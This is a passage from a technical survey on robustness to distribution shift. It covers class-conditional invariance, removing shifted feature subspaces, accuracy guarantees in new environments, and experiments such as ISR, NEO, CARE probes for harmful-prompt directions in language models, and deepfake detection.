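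Both members of a pair have the same label, so a developer can group the pairs by class and run the eigenvector step once per group. This gives each class its own shift subspace, which the pairwise rules and distance scores need. Bai and colleagues pool the pairs of all classes in their experiments, so the advantages and disadvantages of grouping described here are inferences from the model and their bound.

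Grouping the pairs by class can find a shifted direction that pooling misses. In the running example with uneven noise, the pooled covariance had entries 2, 0.125 and 0.2, so removing two directions discarded axis 3 instead of axis 2. The second class's own pairs have entries 0, 0.25 and 0.2, so their leading direction is axis 2, the one that shifts for that class. The first class's pairs give axis 1. Pooling missed axis 2 because it averaged the second class's weak shift with pairs in which that shift never occurs.

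Estimating a separate subspace for each class leaves fewer pairs for each estimate. Waterbirds-INV has 184 pairs of landbirds and 56 of waterbirds. If the two classes shift in the same directions with the same strength, pooling all 240 pairs makes the error in the estimated waterbird subspace about half as large as using the 56 waterbird pairs alone, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and √(240/56) is about 2.1.

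If the classes shift in different directions, pooling has no such advantage. The pooled covariance is the average of the class covariances, weighted by their numbers of pairs, so a direction in which only waterbirds shift keeps 56/240 of its strength. When noise is small, the error depends on the product of this strength and the number of pairs, which pooling does not change. When noise is large, the error bound is about half as large for separate estimates as for pooled ones.

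An experiment by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen gives some indirect evidence on what happens when one class has no pairs. They trained a network to tell men from women in photographs where men mostly wore glasses and women did not, and reversed this pattern in the test set. The training data included 500 grouped photographs of the same people. When half of these showed men, CoRe had an error of 24.1%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training. When all of them showed men, the errors were 35.7% and 49.4%. CoRe's advantage was about 14 points in both cases, so pairs from one class still helped with the task as a whole, as one would expect if glasses change the features of men and women in similar ways.

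Estimating a separate subspace for each class soon becomes impractical as the number of classes grows. A hundred classes with five shift directions each need at least 500 pairs even without noise, and many times more for accurate estimates with noise. A compromise is to pool classes that probably respond alike, such as different species of waterbird, and keep separate subspaces for very different groups, such as birds and sculptures.

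## What can be guaranteed about accuracy in a new environment

If enough of the shift model is true, a developer who has removed the shifted directions can tell a new hospital how accurate the classifier will be there. The developer can guarantee less under weaker assumptions.

### A certificate from training data

If class-conditional invariance holds exactly and the classifier uses only the projected features Px, its accuracy on class y is the same in all the training hospitals and in a hospital that has supplied no data. The developer can measure this accuracy on labelled examples set aside from the training environments.

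The only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. If the classifier is right on a share a of n held-out examples of a class, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that its true accuracy on that class is at least

a − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If measured accuracy is 85% on 2,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true accuracy is at least 82.2%, with 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation raises this limit to about 83.6%. With only 100 examples, Hoeffding's limit drops to 72.7%. Certifying many classes at once lowers the limit only slightly. For 100 classes, each with 2,000 examples and 85% measured accuracy, the limit is 80.6% for all of them simultaneously.

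The held-out examples must not be used to estimate the subspace, choose the number of directions or fit the classifier, but they can all come from one environment. Finding P requires data from several hospitals, but once P is right, 2,000 tumour patches from one hospital are as good as 2,000 from ten.

This argument does not require Gaussian noise or a linear classifier, unlike the minimax rule for known directions. But the 95% accounts only for random variation in the sample, not for the chance that invariance fails.

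### When class frequencies change

A guarantee for each class also gives one for overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of tumour patches and 75% of normal ones. Its overall accuracy is 85% where half the patches contain tumour and 77% where a tenth do. It can't fall below 75%, the lower of the two class accuracies, whatever the share of tumour patches.

The new hospital's unlabelled images are enough to estimate its class frequencies. If a share π of its patches contain tumour, the classifier flags a share 0.95π + 0.25(1 − π), so if it flags 32%, π must be 10%. Earlier work used this calculation for pure label shift, and Wu and colleagues extend it to data whose class-conditional distributions also change. They first learn features that are conditionally invariant across the training environments, then estimate the new class frequencies from the predictions of a classifier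 that uses those features. Finally, they retrain the classifier with more weight on the classes that are more common in the new environment.

An inaccurate classifier gives poor frequency estimates. In the example, the classifier flags tumour patches 70 percentage points more often than normal ones, so any error in the flagged share is multiplied by 1/0.70, or about 1.4, in the estimate. If the gap were ten points, the error would be multiplied by ten.

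Adjusting to the new class frequencies can also greatly reduce accuracy on the rare class. In the running example, the projected rule compares the third coordinate with zero and is right on 84.1% of each class. If the first class makes up 10% of a new environment, the threshold with the best overall accuracy is 1.10. Using it raises overall accuracy to 93.0% but lowers accuracy on the first class to 46.1%. A hospital looking for rare tumours may well prefer the original threshold.

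Some adaptation methods instead use the unlabelled images to find features whose pooled distribution, over all classes, is the same in the old and new environments. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that if label frequencies differ and the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, no features can satisfy both this condition and class-conditional invariance. For two classes, linear independence only means that the distributions are not identical.

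If features have the same pooled distribution in two hospitals, a two-class classifier that uses only those features predicts "tumour" equally often in both. If half the patches contain tumour in one hospital and a tenth in the other, the classifier's error rates in the two hospitals must therefore add up to at least 40%.

### Class-conditional and predictive invariance compared

Under class-conditional invariance, the label frequencies can change but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. Predictive invariance instead fixes the probability of each label given the features, while the mix of feature values can change. The table shows the difference for one feature, a finding that is present or absent on a scan.

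| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Finding present, among the ill | 80% | 80% | 31% |
| Finding present, among the healthy | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Ill, among those with the finding | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| Ill, among those without it | 20% | 3% | 20% |

Between A and B, class-conditional invariance holds but predictive invariance fails. The reverse is true between A and C. At B, a rule that predicts illness whenever the finding is present still detects 80% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy. But a doctor who learned at A that a positive result means an 80% chance of illness would be badly wrong at B. At C, a positive result still means an 80% chance of illness, but the rule misses 69% of the ill.

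Class-conditional invariance therefore guarantees the accuracy on each class, but the best threshold and the predicted probabilities may have to change. Predictive invariance keeps the probabilities correct and the best decision for each feature value the same, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy. For example, if half the patients with unclear scans are ill, a hospital where nearly all scans are unclear will have an accuracy near 50%, whatever rule it uses. This is why GRIT's risk bound needs a separate term for changes in the projected features.

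If both conditions hold and every feature value can occur in both classes, Bayes' rule fixes the ratio of the class frequencies, so the joint distribution of label and projected features cannot change between environments.

Which assumption is more plausible depends on how the labels arise. Wu and colleagues point out that class-conditional invariance occurs naturally when the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and the environment does not affect some of those features. Even then, a different mix of patients can break it, as with the hospital that sees larger tumours. Predictive invariance is more natural when a person assigns the label from the relevant features, regardless of the mix of cases.

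### The effect of leakage

The certificate holds only if the classifier completely ignores the joint shift span. With an estimated subspace, the classifier is usually still somewhat sensitive to that span, and the guarantee then depends on how far the classes can move.

Scale the weight vector to length one and measure all distances in noise standard deviations. Let m be the margin, the distance from a class's centre to the decision boundary before the shift. Let ℓ be the length of the leakage and ρ the length of the largest possible shift. A shift changes the score by its dot product with the leakage, so it can lower the score by at most ℓρ. In the worst environment, accuracy on the class is

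Φ(m − ℓρ).

With a margin of 1 and no leakage, this is 84.1%. With leakage of 0.1 and a shift of size 5, it is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%.

| Leakage | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83.1% | 81.6% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 72.6% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

The slope of Φ is at most 0.4, so leakage ℓ and a shift of size ρ reduce accuracy by at most 0.4ℓρ. For shifts of size 5, leakage of 0.005 or less keeps the loss below one percentage point.

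Removing enough leakage to withstand a large shift takes a lot of data. The ERM rule in the running example has a leakage of 0.71 after scaling. In the earlier calculation with 512 features, removing a direction estimated from 1,000 examples per class mean left about a tenth of the leakage. For a rule with that initial leakage and a margin of 1 after projection, a shift of 5 then lowers accuracy to about 74%. With 10,000 examples per class mean, about a hundredth of the leakage remains and accuracy is about 83%. Such a drop can't be detected in advance with held-out data from the training hospitals, because the classes have not yet moved that far.

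Wu and colleagues give a more general bound that applies to any classifier. The error in the new environment is at most the sum of the reweighted training error, the error in the estimated class weights, and the *deviation from conditional invariance*. This deviation measures how much the rate at which a classifier assigns a given label to examples of a given class can differ between the new environment and a training environment. It is the largest such difference across all classifiers of the chosen type, all labels and classes, and all training environments.

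For linear features in the label-specific model, the deviation is at most the largest value of √(2ζΠ) over the classes. Π, which a developer can compute, is the average squared difference between the class's mean features in the first training environment and in each of the others, in units of the noise. The factor ζ measures how large the new shift is compared with the training shifts, so computing it requires data from the new environment.

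The bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. Suppose the first training environment has no shift, the others have shifts of size 2, and the new one has a shift of size 5 in the same direction. With leakage of 0.1, the bound on the deviation is 0.71, whereas accuracy in the example above fell by only 0.15. The bound is more useful for justifying training methods that penalize differences between the class means, which are the part of the bound a developer can control.

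### Directions that training never showed

The calculation with leakage still treats every direction outside the joint shift span as fixed. But by the counting rule, the class means from three hospitals reveal at most two of a class's shift directions. With 512 features, at least 510 other directions might still shift in a new hospital.

If features could shift without limit in every unseen direction, a robust classifier would have nothing left to use, and no accuracy above chance could be guaranteed. Every guarantee therefore relies on a limit for shifts in unseen directions. The label-specific model with a known span sets that limit to zero, but a small positive limit is more realistic. If each class can also move by up to 0.25 noise standard deviations in any unseen direction, a classifier with a margin of 1 and no leakage has an accuracy of at least Φ(0.75), or 77.3%.

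Kostin and colleagues calculate what is still achievable in linear regression. The training environments determine the causal coefficients β* only along the directions in which they shift the features. The worst-case error is therefore *partially identified*, which means the data narrow it down to a set of possible values. Their method minimizes the largest of these values.

One unseen direction is enough to show how this works. Suppose the feature has variance 1 along it and the best weight in training is 1, while the true coefficient could be anywhere between −2 and 2. If the new shift has mean square γ, a predictor with weight b has a worst-case error of

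(b − 1)² + γ(2 + |b|)²,

plus a constant. The first term is the accuracy lost without a shift. The second is the harm from a shift when the true coefficient is as far from b as possible. The best weight is 1 when γ is zero, 0.4 when γ is 0.25, and exactly zero once γ reaches 0.5. Kostin and colleagues prove that the general pattern is the same, so the best predictor uses unseen directions if shifts along them are small and ignores them if shifts are large.

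In Kostin and colleagues' model, even the best predictor's error grows in proportion to γ, because the shift changes the response by an unknown amount. Classification is easier in the label-specific model because a shift moves the features but not the label, so a classifier that ignores the shifted direction keeps its accuracy. In both cases, the limit on unseen shifts has to come from outside the training data. Anchor regression also needs this limit. Kostin and colleagues show that when the new shifts lie entirely in unseen directions, its error grows at the same rate as that of ordinary least squares.

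#### An impossibility result for linear classification

A new environment can also bring unfamiliar values of a familiar feature. Suppose a lesion's diameter alone determines the diagnosis, and in the training hospitals all healthy patients have lesions under 4 mm and all ill ones have lesions over 6 mm. Any threshold between 4 and 6 mm fits the data. If the true threshold is 4.5 mm but the learner picks 5 mm, then in a new hospital where every patient has a 4.8 mm lesion, the classifier labels every patient healthy when all of them are ill.

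Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). In their model, a fixed hyperplane in the invariant features determines the label, apart from a constant share q of random label errors. The distribution of the features can change freely between environments. If the invariant features in training are bounded and leave a gap around the hyperplane, every deterministic algorithm has an error above q in some new environment. Adding training environments does not help as long as the gap remains.

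Linear regression does not have this problem, because measurements on one stretch of a line determine the rest of it. The theorem does not contradict the certificate. Ahuja and colleagues assume predictive invariance, which allows all the examples in a new environment to fall in the gap. Under class-conditional invariance, the projected features of each class keep their distribution, so they cannot move into the gap.

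One option is to assume that every value of the invariant features in a new environment also occurs in training. Even then, ERM and IRM can fail when the spurious features take new values, because a classifier that gives a spurious feature a small weight may still make no errors in training. Ahuja and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the classifier's output, which favours classifiers that don't use the spurious feature. On the cows and camels benchmark with three environments, the penalty cut ERM's error from 42% to 0%. On the benchmark with random spurious means, it made no real difference (49% against 48%).

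#### Hospitals that record the same facts differently

So far, one projection has served every environment. This may be unrealistic for medical records, because hospitals code the same condition in different ways. Gu, Liao and Cai (2026), in *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS*, describe the features in environment e as

x = B f + A_e h + noise,

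where f and h are a small number of hidden factors. The matrix B is the same everywhere, so they call f the invariant factors. The matrix A_e belongs to the environment.

Their method, ATLAS, uses unlabelled data to find the subspace in which each environment's factors vary, then searches for the directions that all these subspaces share. For example, if one hospital's factors vary in the plane of axes 1 and 3 and another's in the plane of axes 2 and 3, the average of the two projection matrices is diagonal with entries 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The eigenvalue of 1 shows that axis 3 is shared.

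Gu and colleagues prove that a predictor using only the invariant factors is minimax-optimal in a new environment with no labels of any kind. The unlabelled data determine h only up to an unknown rotation, so a weight on h that helps under one rotation hurts under another. Optimality here is measured by squared error after the best increasing recalibration of the score, so the theorem concerns how well the score ranks patients and does not cover the error rate at a fixed threshold.

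If the new environment also supplies auxiliary labels, which are noisy measurements related to the same factors, ATLAS can match part of h across environments and add it to the predictor. Gu and colleagues prove that this larger predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error when spurious factors can relate to the outcome in any way. With or without auxiliary labels, ATLAS needs unlabelled data from the new environment, because in general no single linear map extracts the invariant factors everywhere. It also assumes that the environments share no directions except those of B and that f and h are uncorrelated. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that observational data cannot refute this assumption.

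### What data from the new environment add

Ignoring a shifted direction is the right choice before the new environment is known, but that direction may be useful again afterwards. In the running example with s = −4 and t = 0, the first class has moved to (−3, 0, 1) and the second is at (−1, 0, −1). The projected rule still classifies 84.1% of points correctly. A rule designed for this environment would also use axis 1, with the opposite sign from training, and classify 92.1% correctly.

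#### Unlabelled examples

Unlabelled examples can show that some other classifier has failed. Wu and colleagues compare its predictions with those of a conditionally invariant classifier, in training and in the new environment. If the class frequencies have not changed, the error of any classifier in the new environment is at least

its training error + the increase in disagreement − 2 × the invariant classifier's training error.

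Suppose a classifier has a training error of 2% and disagrees with the invariant classifier on 6% of the training examples but on 60% of the new ones. If the invariant classifier has a training error of 5%, the first classifier is wrong on at least 2 + (60 − 6) − 2 × 5 = 46% of the new examples. The test works only if the invariant classifier is quite accurate, because the bound subtracts twice its error.

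#### A few labelled examples

Labelled examples from the new environment can help adapt a model as well as detect a problem, and few are needed when the change is low-dimensional. Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, prove this for linear regression with squared error. A method that uses only n labelled examples from the new environment has a worst-case excess error of order d/n, where d is the number of features. If the environments differ in only r directions and other data are plentiful, a method that also uses those data can reduce this to order r/n. With 512 features and six directions, 100 labelled examples are far too few for the first method but a reasonable number for the second.

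One of the three kinds of shift they study is close to the label-specific model. The response produces the features, and the strength of its effect on each feature changes with the environment. Their method for this case has three steps:

1. Estimate the shifted directions from the training environments.
2. Fit a predictor that ignores them.
3. Use the few labelled examples from the new environment to correct this predictor, but only within a small subspace.

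The correction lies in the span of Σ⁻¹V, where V is a basis for the shifted directions and Σ is the covariance of the features in the new environment. It lies there rather than in the span of V because changing the weight of one feature also changes the best weights of the features correlated with it. The method gets Σ from unlabelled examples from the new environment. Without them, it can use a training covariance instead, but must then correct one extra direction. Ha and Chen also prove that no method can improve on the order r/n without these unlabelled examples.

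The theorem assumes that the new shift lies in the span of the training shifts. A few labels therefore help when the new shift combines the training shifts in a new way, but the guarantee does not cover a shift in a direction outside their span.

Ha and Chen tested the method on simulated data with 100 features and four shifted directions, on a laboratory device in which light passes through polarizers to sensors, and on infrared spectra of mangoes, from which they predicted dry-matter content. The table gives excess squared error for the simulation and squared error for the other two. "Few labels" means 100, 40 and 60 labels for the three tests, in that order, and "many labels" means about 2,500, 4,000 and 993.

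| Method | Simulation | Light device | Mangoes of a new variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant predictor, no new labels | 0.84 | 0.079 | 1.01 |
| Invariant predictor corrected with few labels | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.66 |
| Least squares on the few labels alone | over 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.65 |
| Least squares on many labels | 0.09 | 0.050 | 0.54 |

The few labels greatly improved the invariant predictor in all three tests, but the comparison with least squares on those labels alone is less impressive. Least squares had an enormous error in the simulation partly because, without regularization, it is most unstable when there are as many examples as features. Some regularization would have helped a lot. On the mangoes, least squares did as well as the corrected predictor. With a second variety, the corrected predictor had an error of 1.41 and least squares 1.55. All the mango experiments also set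 aside 120 labelled fruit for tuning, twice as many as they used for fitting.

Choosing the wrong model of the shift can greatly increase the error. In another simulation, a hidden variable added noise to both the features and the response in the new environment. The method above had an excess error of about 55, compared with 0.28 for the method designed for that kind of shift. Ha and Chen recommend running several methods and choosing between them on a small labelled validation set. The number of validation examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate methods.

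### What leaving out an environment can test

A developer can simulate a new environment by leaving out one training hospital, estimating the shift subspaces from the others and testing the classifier on the one left out. If the projected features of a class have a different distribution at the left-out hospital, either class-conditional invariance fails or some shifted directions did not appear in the other hospitals' data. The test also shows whether the certified accuracy of each class holds at that hospital. Wu and colleagues note that labelled data can confirm conditional invariance across the training environments, but that extending it to a new one is an assumption.

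Comparing the classifier's scores works better than comparing the full feature vectors. With 1,000 examples of a class on each side, the difference in mean score has a standard error of about 0.045 noise standard deviations, so a change of 0.15 is detectable. In 512 dimensions, the sampling error of the difference between the mean vectors has a length of about 1, which would easily hide such a change.

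A leave-one-out test can fail even when all the environments together reveal every direction in which a class shifts. With three hospitals, for example, the class means can reveal two directions, but only one when a hospital is left out. A class that shifts in two directions may therefore fail every such test.

Success in a few hospitals is weak evidence that a classifier will work in others. If a finished classifier works in three hospitals that were not used to build it, and hospitals are independent draws from one population, it could still fail in up to 63% of hospitals in that population, at 95% confidence. After 30 successes without a failure, the limit is about 10%. These figures do not apply if the next hospital comes from a different population, for example because it uses a new type of scanner. No number of such tests can rule out a future shift in a direction that has not varied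 across the hospitals seen so far.

Unlabelled data from the new hospital provide a further check on class-conditional invariance. If it holds, the projected features must follow a mixture of the known class distributions, in which only the proportions can differ. In the running example, the variance of the third coordinate is 2 minus the square of its mean, whatever the class frequencies. A scanner that raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.5 would break this relation, and a modest number of images would be enough to detect the change.

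The check can't detect whether the two classes have swapped positions. Suppose both classes are equally frequent. If the first class moved to −1 on the third coordinate and the second to 1, the mixture would look the same, but accuracy would fall from 84.1% to 15.9%. Twenty labelled examples are enough to tell the difference, because the classifier would get about 17 right if the classes had not swapped and about 3 if they had.

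## Whether features of trained networks shift in this way

If a bird moves steadily across a photograph, the vector of raw pixel values follows a curve, and no small set of fixed directions spans these curves for all birds. Raw text also lacks this linear structure. Developers therefore apply the shift model to the features of trained networks. There is good evidence that these features contain what a classifier needs in a new environment, but much less that environments move each class in only a few directions, or that the directions differ between classes.

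### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail in a new environment because it has learned the wrong features or because its last layer puts the wrong weights on good ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested which was the case in the paper that introduced Domain-Adjusted Regression. They used image benchmarks from DomainBed, in which the environments are, for example, photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on all environments but one, then froze its features and fitted a new logistic regression to them. For this last step they added labelled images from the left-out environment, which are normally withheld, to the training data. They measured accuracy on other images from that environment.

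The refitted classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all the environments, including the new one, though in a few cases it was about five points behind. A linear classifier with enough features can fit almost any labels, so the refit might have worked well even without the ERM training. But refitting on the network's features from before that training did not reliably work well, which suggests that the ERM training had produced the useful features.

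This experiment shows that a linear rule on ERM features can work in the new environment, but not that a developer could find the rule without labels from that environment, or that the rule does not depend on the shifted directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect a few new labels to be enough, but the experiment doesn't test this because they used DomainBed's standard split, which puts 80% of each environment's images in the training set.

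They also compared linear methods that use no data from the new environment, all on the same frozen features. The table shows their 2022 results, averaged over the environments of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | ERM | ERM, environments weighted equally | IRM | Domain-Adjusted Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
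| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

Domain-Adjusted Regression improves on ERM by at most about three points, far less than the gain from cheating. It does no better than ERM on VLCS, and on DomainNet, giving every environment equal weight achieves most of the improvement.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that no method beat ERM on DomainBed in a fair comparison of whole networks. IRM and Group DRO were 5 to 10 points worse than ERM in some DomainNet environments. This gap disappears on frozen features, so these methods probably did poorly partly because it is hard to train a whole network with them.

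### ISR on trained networks

Wang and colleagues applied ISR to trained networks on three datasets. They used ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions in the MultiNLI training data often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so negation is a spurious feature.

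They treated each value of the spurious feature, such as a land or water background, as an environment. They ran ISR on the features of a late layer and replaced the network's last layer with the resulting classifier. The worst-group accuracies below date from before 2025.

| Dataset | Network trained with | Original last layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
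| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

With two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction, yet applying it after ERM raised worst-group accuracy by 7 to 13 points, as one would expect if much of the harmful shift lay along a single direction. Estimating that direction took few labels, since ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when Wang and colleagues kept the background labels of only 10% of the Waterbirds training images (about 480).

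ISR-Cov's 33-point gain on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%. ISR applied to networks trained with ERM never matched Group DRO, which uses the same information about the spurious feature. ISR added less than three points to networks trained with Group DRO.

The table also does not separate the effect of projection from that of fitting a new last layer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kirichenko and others that retraining only the last layer on balanced data matches or beats Group DRO. A cleaner comparison used frozen CLIP features on Waterbirds, where ISR had higher average and worst-group accuracy than an ordinary linear classifier on the same features. This agrees with GRIT's results on CLIP features.

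In a harder test, each of ten digit classes had its own usual colour in training but random colours at test time. ISR-Multiclass raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.2% to 78.5%, and its accuracy on the ten worst combinations of digit and colour from 2.4% to 39.6%. The average was still far below the 99.0% that an oracle reaches. This may be because colour shifted the features in ways that a linear projection cannot remove, or because the network relied so much on colour that it never learned the shapes well.

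### Measuring the shift directly

Accuracy is indirect evidence about how features move. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) measured the movement directly in a vision transformer with 768 features. It used ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur or fog. Each clean photograph and its corrupted copy form a matched pair.

For each of 50,000 pairs, they recorded which feature changed the most. When the corruption changed the contrast, fewer than 20 of the 768 features accounted for the largest change in 95% of the pairs. For every corruption, fewer than 50 features did so in 80% of the pairs.

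These counts do not show that a few features account for most of the change. If one feature always changes by 2 and the other 767 change by 1 each, that feature ranks first every time but accounts for only 0.5% of the total squared change. The number of features with large changes also need not equal the number of shift directions. A shift that adds the same amount to all 768 features has one direction, while 20 features that change independently give 20 directions.

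Counting the directions of a shift requires the eigenvalues of the differences. By that measure, background changes in Bai and colleagues' CLIP features spread over far more directions than the few the theory assumes. Class means might shift in fewer directions, because averaging removes much of the variation in how individual images' features change.

#### Shared or label-specific

Murphy and colleagues also split the change in each image's features into three parts:

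corrupted features = clean features + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ.

Here Δ_G is the shift of the overall mean, Δ_c is the additional shift of the mean of class c, and δ is the rest, which differs from image to image. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the features of the corrupted and clean versions of each image, which is 1 if they point the same way. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the cosine averaged −0.44. Subtracting Δ_G raised it to 0.51, and subtracting Δ_c as well raised it to 0.64. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the part of the shift common to all classes.

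The class-specific correction wasn't a clear improvement, because it increased the average difference in length between corrected and clean features from 3.65 to 5.47. A cosine of 0.64 also corresponds to an angle of about 50°, so much of the change was specific to individual images. The label-specific model doesn't account for this variation, since it moves every example of a class by the same vector.

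The success of NEO, a correction method that Murphy and colleagues based on these measurements, also suggests that classes share a shift. NEO subtracts the mean of the corrupted features from each example's features, which changes only the constant in each class's linear score. With one batch of 64 unlabelled images, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. A mean estimated from images of a single class also improved accuracy on the other 999 classes.

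The cosines are weak evidence about whether shifts are generally shared across labels or label-specific, because they come from one corruption and one network. Artificial noise also follows the same formula for every image, whereas a new hospital or landscape could easily affect different classes in different ways.

*Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (Alvandi and Rezaei, 2025) analyzes networks trained to give similar examples similar features. It allows the mean of each class to shift by its own vector δ_c between pretraining and later use. The shift affects the paper's bound on the loss only through the differences δ_c − δ_c′ between classes, so a shift common to all classes cancels. This is because the classifier uses the new class means, and a common shift doesn't change the differences between them. A common shift can still affect a classifier with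 fixed weights and thresholds.

Alvandi and Rezaei limit the length of each δ_c but not the number of directions, so their result does not support the assumption that features shift in only a few directions. Also, only the class means move in their proof, and the examples to be classified still come from the pretraining distribution.

A direct test of the label-specific model would compute the mean of each class in many environments, count the directions in which each mean moves, and compare those directions between classes. The test needs many environments because a class's means from a few environments can differ in only a few directions, however complex the true shift is.

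### Deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors often fail on images from new sources. To make these detectors more robust, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, pair each face image with a copy in which they alter properties such as colour, contrast or sharpness in one region. While adapting CLIP to the task, they train a projection onto 64 dimensions, penalising differences between the projected features of each pair. A second penalty keeps the projected features close to those of the original CLIP.

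They trained on one collection of real and manipulated videos and tested on others. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. The table shows the average AUC over three test collections as they added parts of the method.

| Parts added to the adapted CLIP network | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.872 |
| Pair penalty | 0.689 |
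| Projection | 0.891 |
| Projection and pair penalty | 0.903 |
| Pair penalty and original-CLIP penalty | 0.888 |
| All three | 0.908 |

The full method gains 0.036, and removing the projection reduces that gain by 0.020. The pair penalty alone does serious harm, probably because it acts on all the features and suppresses useful ones. It helps once the projection lets unstable variation go into the discarded dimensions.

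Extra trainable weights explain only a small part of the projection's gain, since an unrestricted linear layer in its place reached 0.892. However, these differences are small, and Chen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. The projection scored higher with 64 dimensions than with 32 or 128 on the same test collections, so it may look slightly better than it would on fresh data.

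They also measured how far altering part of an image moves its features, relative to the distance between the average real and average fake image. The ratio was 1.99 for the adapted CLIP network without their method, 0.66 for the projected features and 2.63 for the discarded part. The projection therefore removes much, but not all, of the shift it was trained to remove.

This is still not evidence that the shift is low-dimensional, because the method keeps a few directions and discards the rest. It also uses the same projection for real and fake images, so it does not test whether their shifts differ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear subspace may miss nonlinear interactions between a face's identity, forgery traces and the environment.

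### Concept directions in language models

Researchers often look for a direction in a language model's internal features that indicates a concept, such as whether a request is harmful. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such directions still work when correlations between label and environment change. In one task, the label is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the environment is whether the sentence has a relative clause. In another, the label is whether a prompt is harmful, and the environment is whether the request is direct or disguised, for example as role-play. In training, label and environment match 95% of the time, so nearly all plural subjects have a relative clause. In the hardest test, they match only 5% of the time.

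Their method, CARE, gives each example h from environment z the score

w_0·h + w_z·h + b,

where w_0 is the same in every environment and w_z is specific to environment z. Both vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and CARE fits them together. At test time, a user can apply w_0 alone or add w_z if the environment is known. A comparison method has the same two parts, but first fits w_0 by logistic regression on the pooled data and only then fits the environment-specific part. The table gives accuracy with the correlation reversed.

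| Task and model | Logistic regression | Two-step method, shared part | CARE, shared part | CARE, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 (layer 10) | 19.2% | 13.0% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Singular or plural, Ministral-3B | 7.2% | 7.8% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Harmful prompts, Gemma-2B | 46.5% | 47.0% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B (layer 10) | 33.6% | 32.5% | 44.5% | 42.0% |

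In the first three rows, as in the last-layer experiment, the features contain a direction that works in both environments, but ordinary training doesn't find it. In the last row, even CARE does worse than random guessing.

CARE never projects out a shift subspace, so none of this gain comes from doing that. The perpendicular form alone does not explain the gain either, because the two-step method has the same form and fails. For Gemma-2B, Karlekar and colleagues selected a version of CARE with no explicit penalty for differences between environments, so the gain there cannot come from such a penalty.

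Another of their experiments suggests that even the environment labels matter little for w_0. In the singular-plural task, they randomly flipped a growing share of these labels. When half are flipped, the labels contain no information about the environment. Yet the shared part's accuracy on reversed data never fell below 83.5% for GPT-2 or 72.4% for Ministral-3B, compared with 77.6% for Ministral-3B with correct labels. Most of the advantage over logistic regression in this task must therefore come from something else, perhaps the fixed length of the two vectors or the way training divides the score between them.

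### Shifted directions that carry label information

A direction can change between environments and still be useful in all of them. Suppose the label depends on whether the sum of two independent standard Gaussian features is positive, and a new environment doubles the second feature. A classifier that ignores the second feature is right 75% of the time, one that keeps the original equal weights is right 90%, and one that first halves the second feature is always right. Removing the changed direction is the worst of these options, although it would be the safest if an environment could also reverse the feature's sign.

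Rosenfeld and colleagues use a general version of this case to argue for adjusting features instead of discarding them. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each environment and compared the weight vectors. On VLCS, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.20 to 0.44 without the covariance adjustment and 0.59 to 0.72 with it, depending on which environment they left out. Some of this increase may come from the change of coordinates, which can make weight vectors look more alike even if the environments have the same covariance. VLCS is the benchmark where Domain-Adjusted Regression did not beat ERM, so more similar classifiers did not lead to better accuracy in a new environment.

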